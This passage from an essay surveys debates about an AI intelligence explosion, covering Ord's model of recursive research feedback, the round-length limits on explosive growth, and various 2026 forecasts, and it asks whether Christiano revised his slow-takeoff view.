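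Ord explains how Tom Davidson and colleagues apply this to AI research. If computing power is fixed, more efficient AI means more AI researchers, so r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The model explodes if λ is larger than β. Christiano makes essentially this comparison when he writes that the feedback might overcome diminishing returns. He also mentions limited computing power for experiments, which has no separate term in this equation.

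Ord objects that real AI systems improve in rounds, because developers have to design, train and test each system before it can help with the next. He proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if ability keeps rising without limit and the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. This can't happen if every round takes at least a minute, however much AI improves in each one.

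But an explosion doesn't have to be infinite to be dangerous. If no step in the example above could take less than a month, the first 12 months would bring about four and a half years' worth of progress instead of an unlimited amount. Every year after that would bring 12 years' worth. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would bring many of the same dangers. His result therefore counts against the most extreme mathematical models, but hardly against Christiano's scenario, which requires progress to average about 18 times its old pace for six months.

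Ord also shows that nobody can settle the question yet, because whether growth explodes depends on how each gain affects the next along the whole path, including at levels of ability that no AI has reached. Returns that are weak now could become strong later, or the reverse. METR's twofold speed-up and Epoch AI's 15% cover only a short stretch of that path, so they are evidence but can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long each round takes, since shorter rounds would be an important warning.

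In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The two agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that even 20% calls for serious preparation. They disagreed about how well such AI would treat people, and about how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice.

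In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel moved his forecast for superintelligence to 2030 or sooner, partly because of METR's report. A few months earlier, he had expected it to take most of a decade. Since Christiano, Cotra and Patel all rely on that report, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that people who changed their forecasts because of the report should have believed the companies' statements months earlier. But he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

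### Did he change his mind about takeoff?

Christiano said in his September statement that he "now" believes a rapid acceleration could cause a catastrophe in the very near term. He did not say that he had been wrong about slow takeoff. His claim is about when an explosion might happen, and he could have made it without changing his view of how explosions work.

Christiano had never ruled out a fast takeoff, and had already raised its probability from 30% to 40–50%. His simplified model from 2021 ended in an explosion soon after AI overtook human researchers, so his warnings are quite compatible with the view he had been defending. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly finds the picture remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016, apart from the timing (*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

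The timing matters, though, because if developers build superintelligence in 2027, the world will have skipped most of the years of economic change that Christiano, in his 2018 essay, expected to come first. His one-in-three estimate therefore implies a substantial chance that this part of his forecast was wrong, at least if nobody slows down.

However, his output-doubling test might not show it. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2027, but factories, regulations and people's habits hold back the economy, so that output doubles by 2031 and only later begins to double every year. The takeoff would be slow by his test, even though AI had far exceeded human ability years before output began doubling every year.
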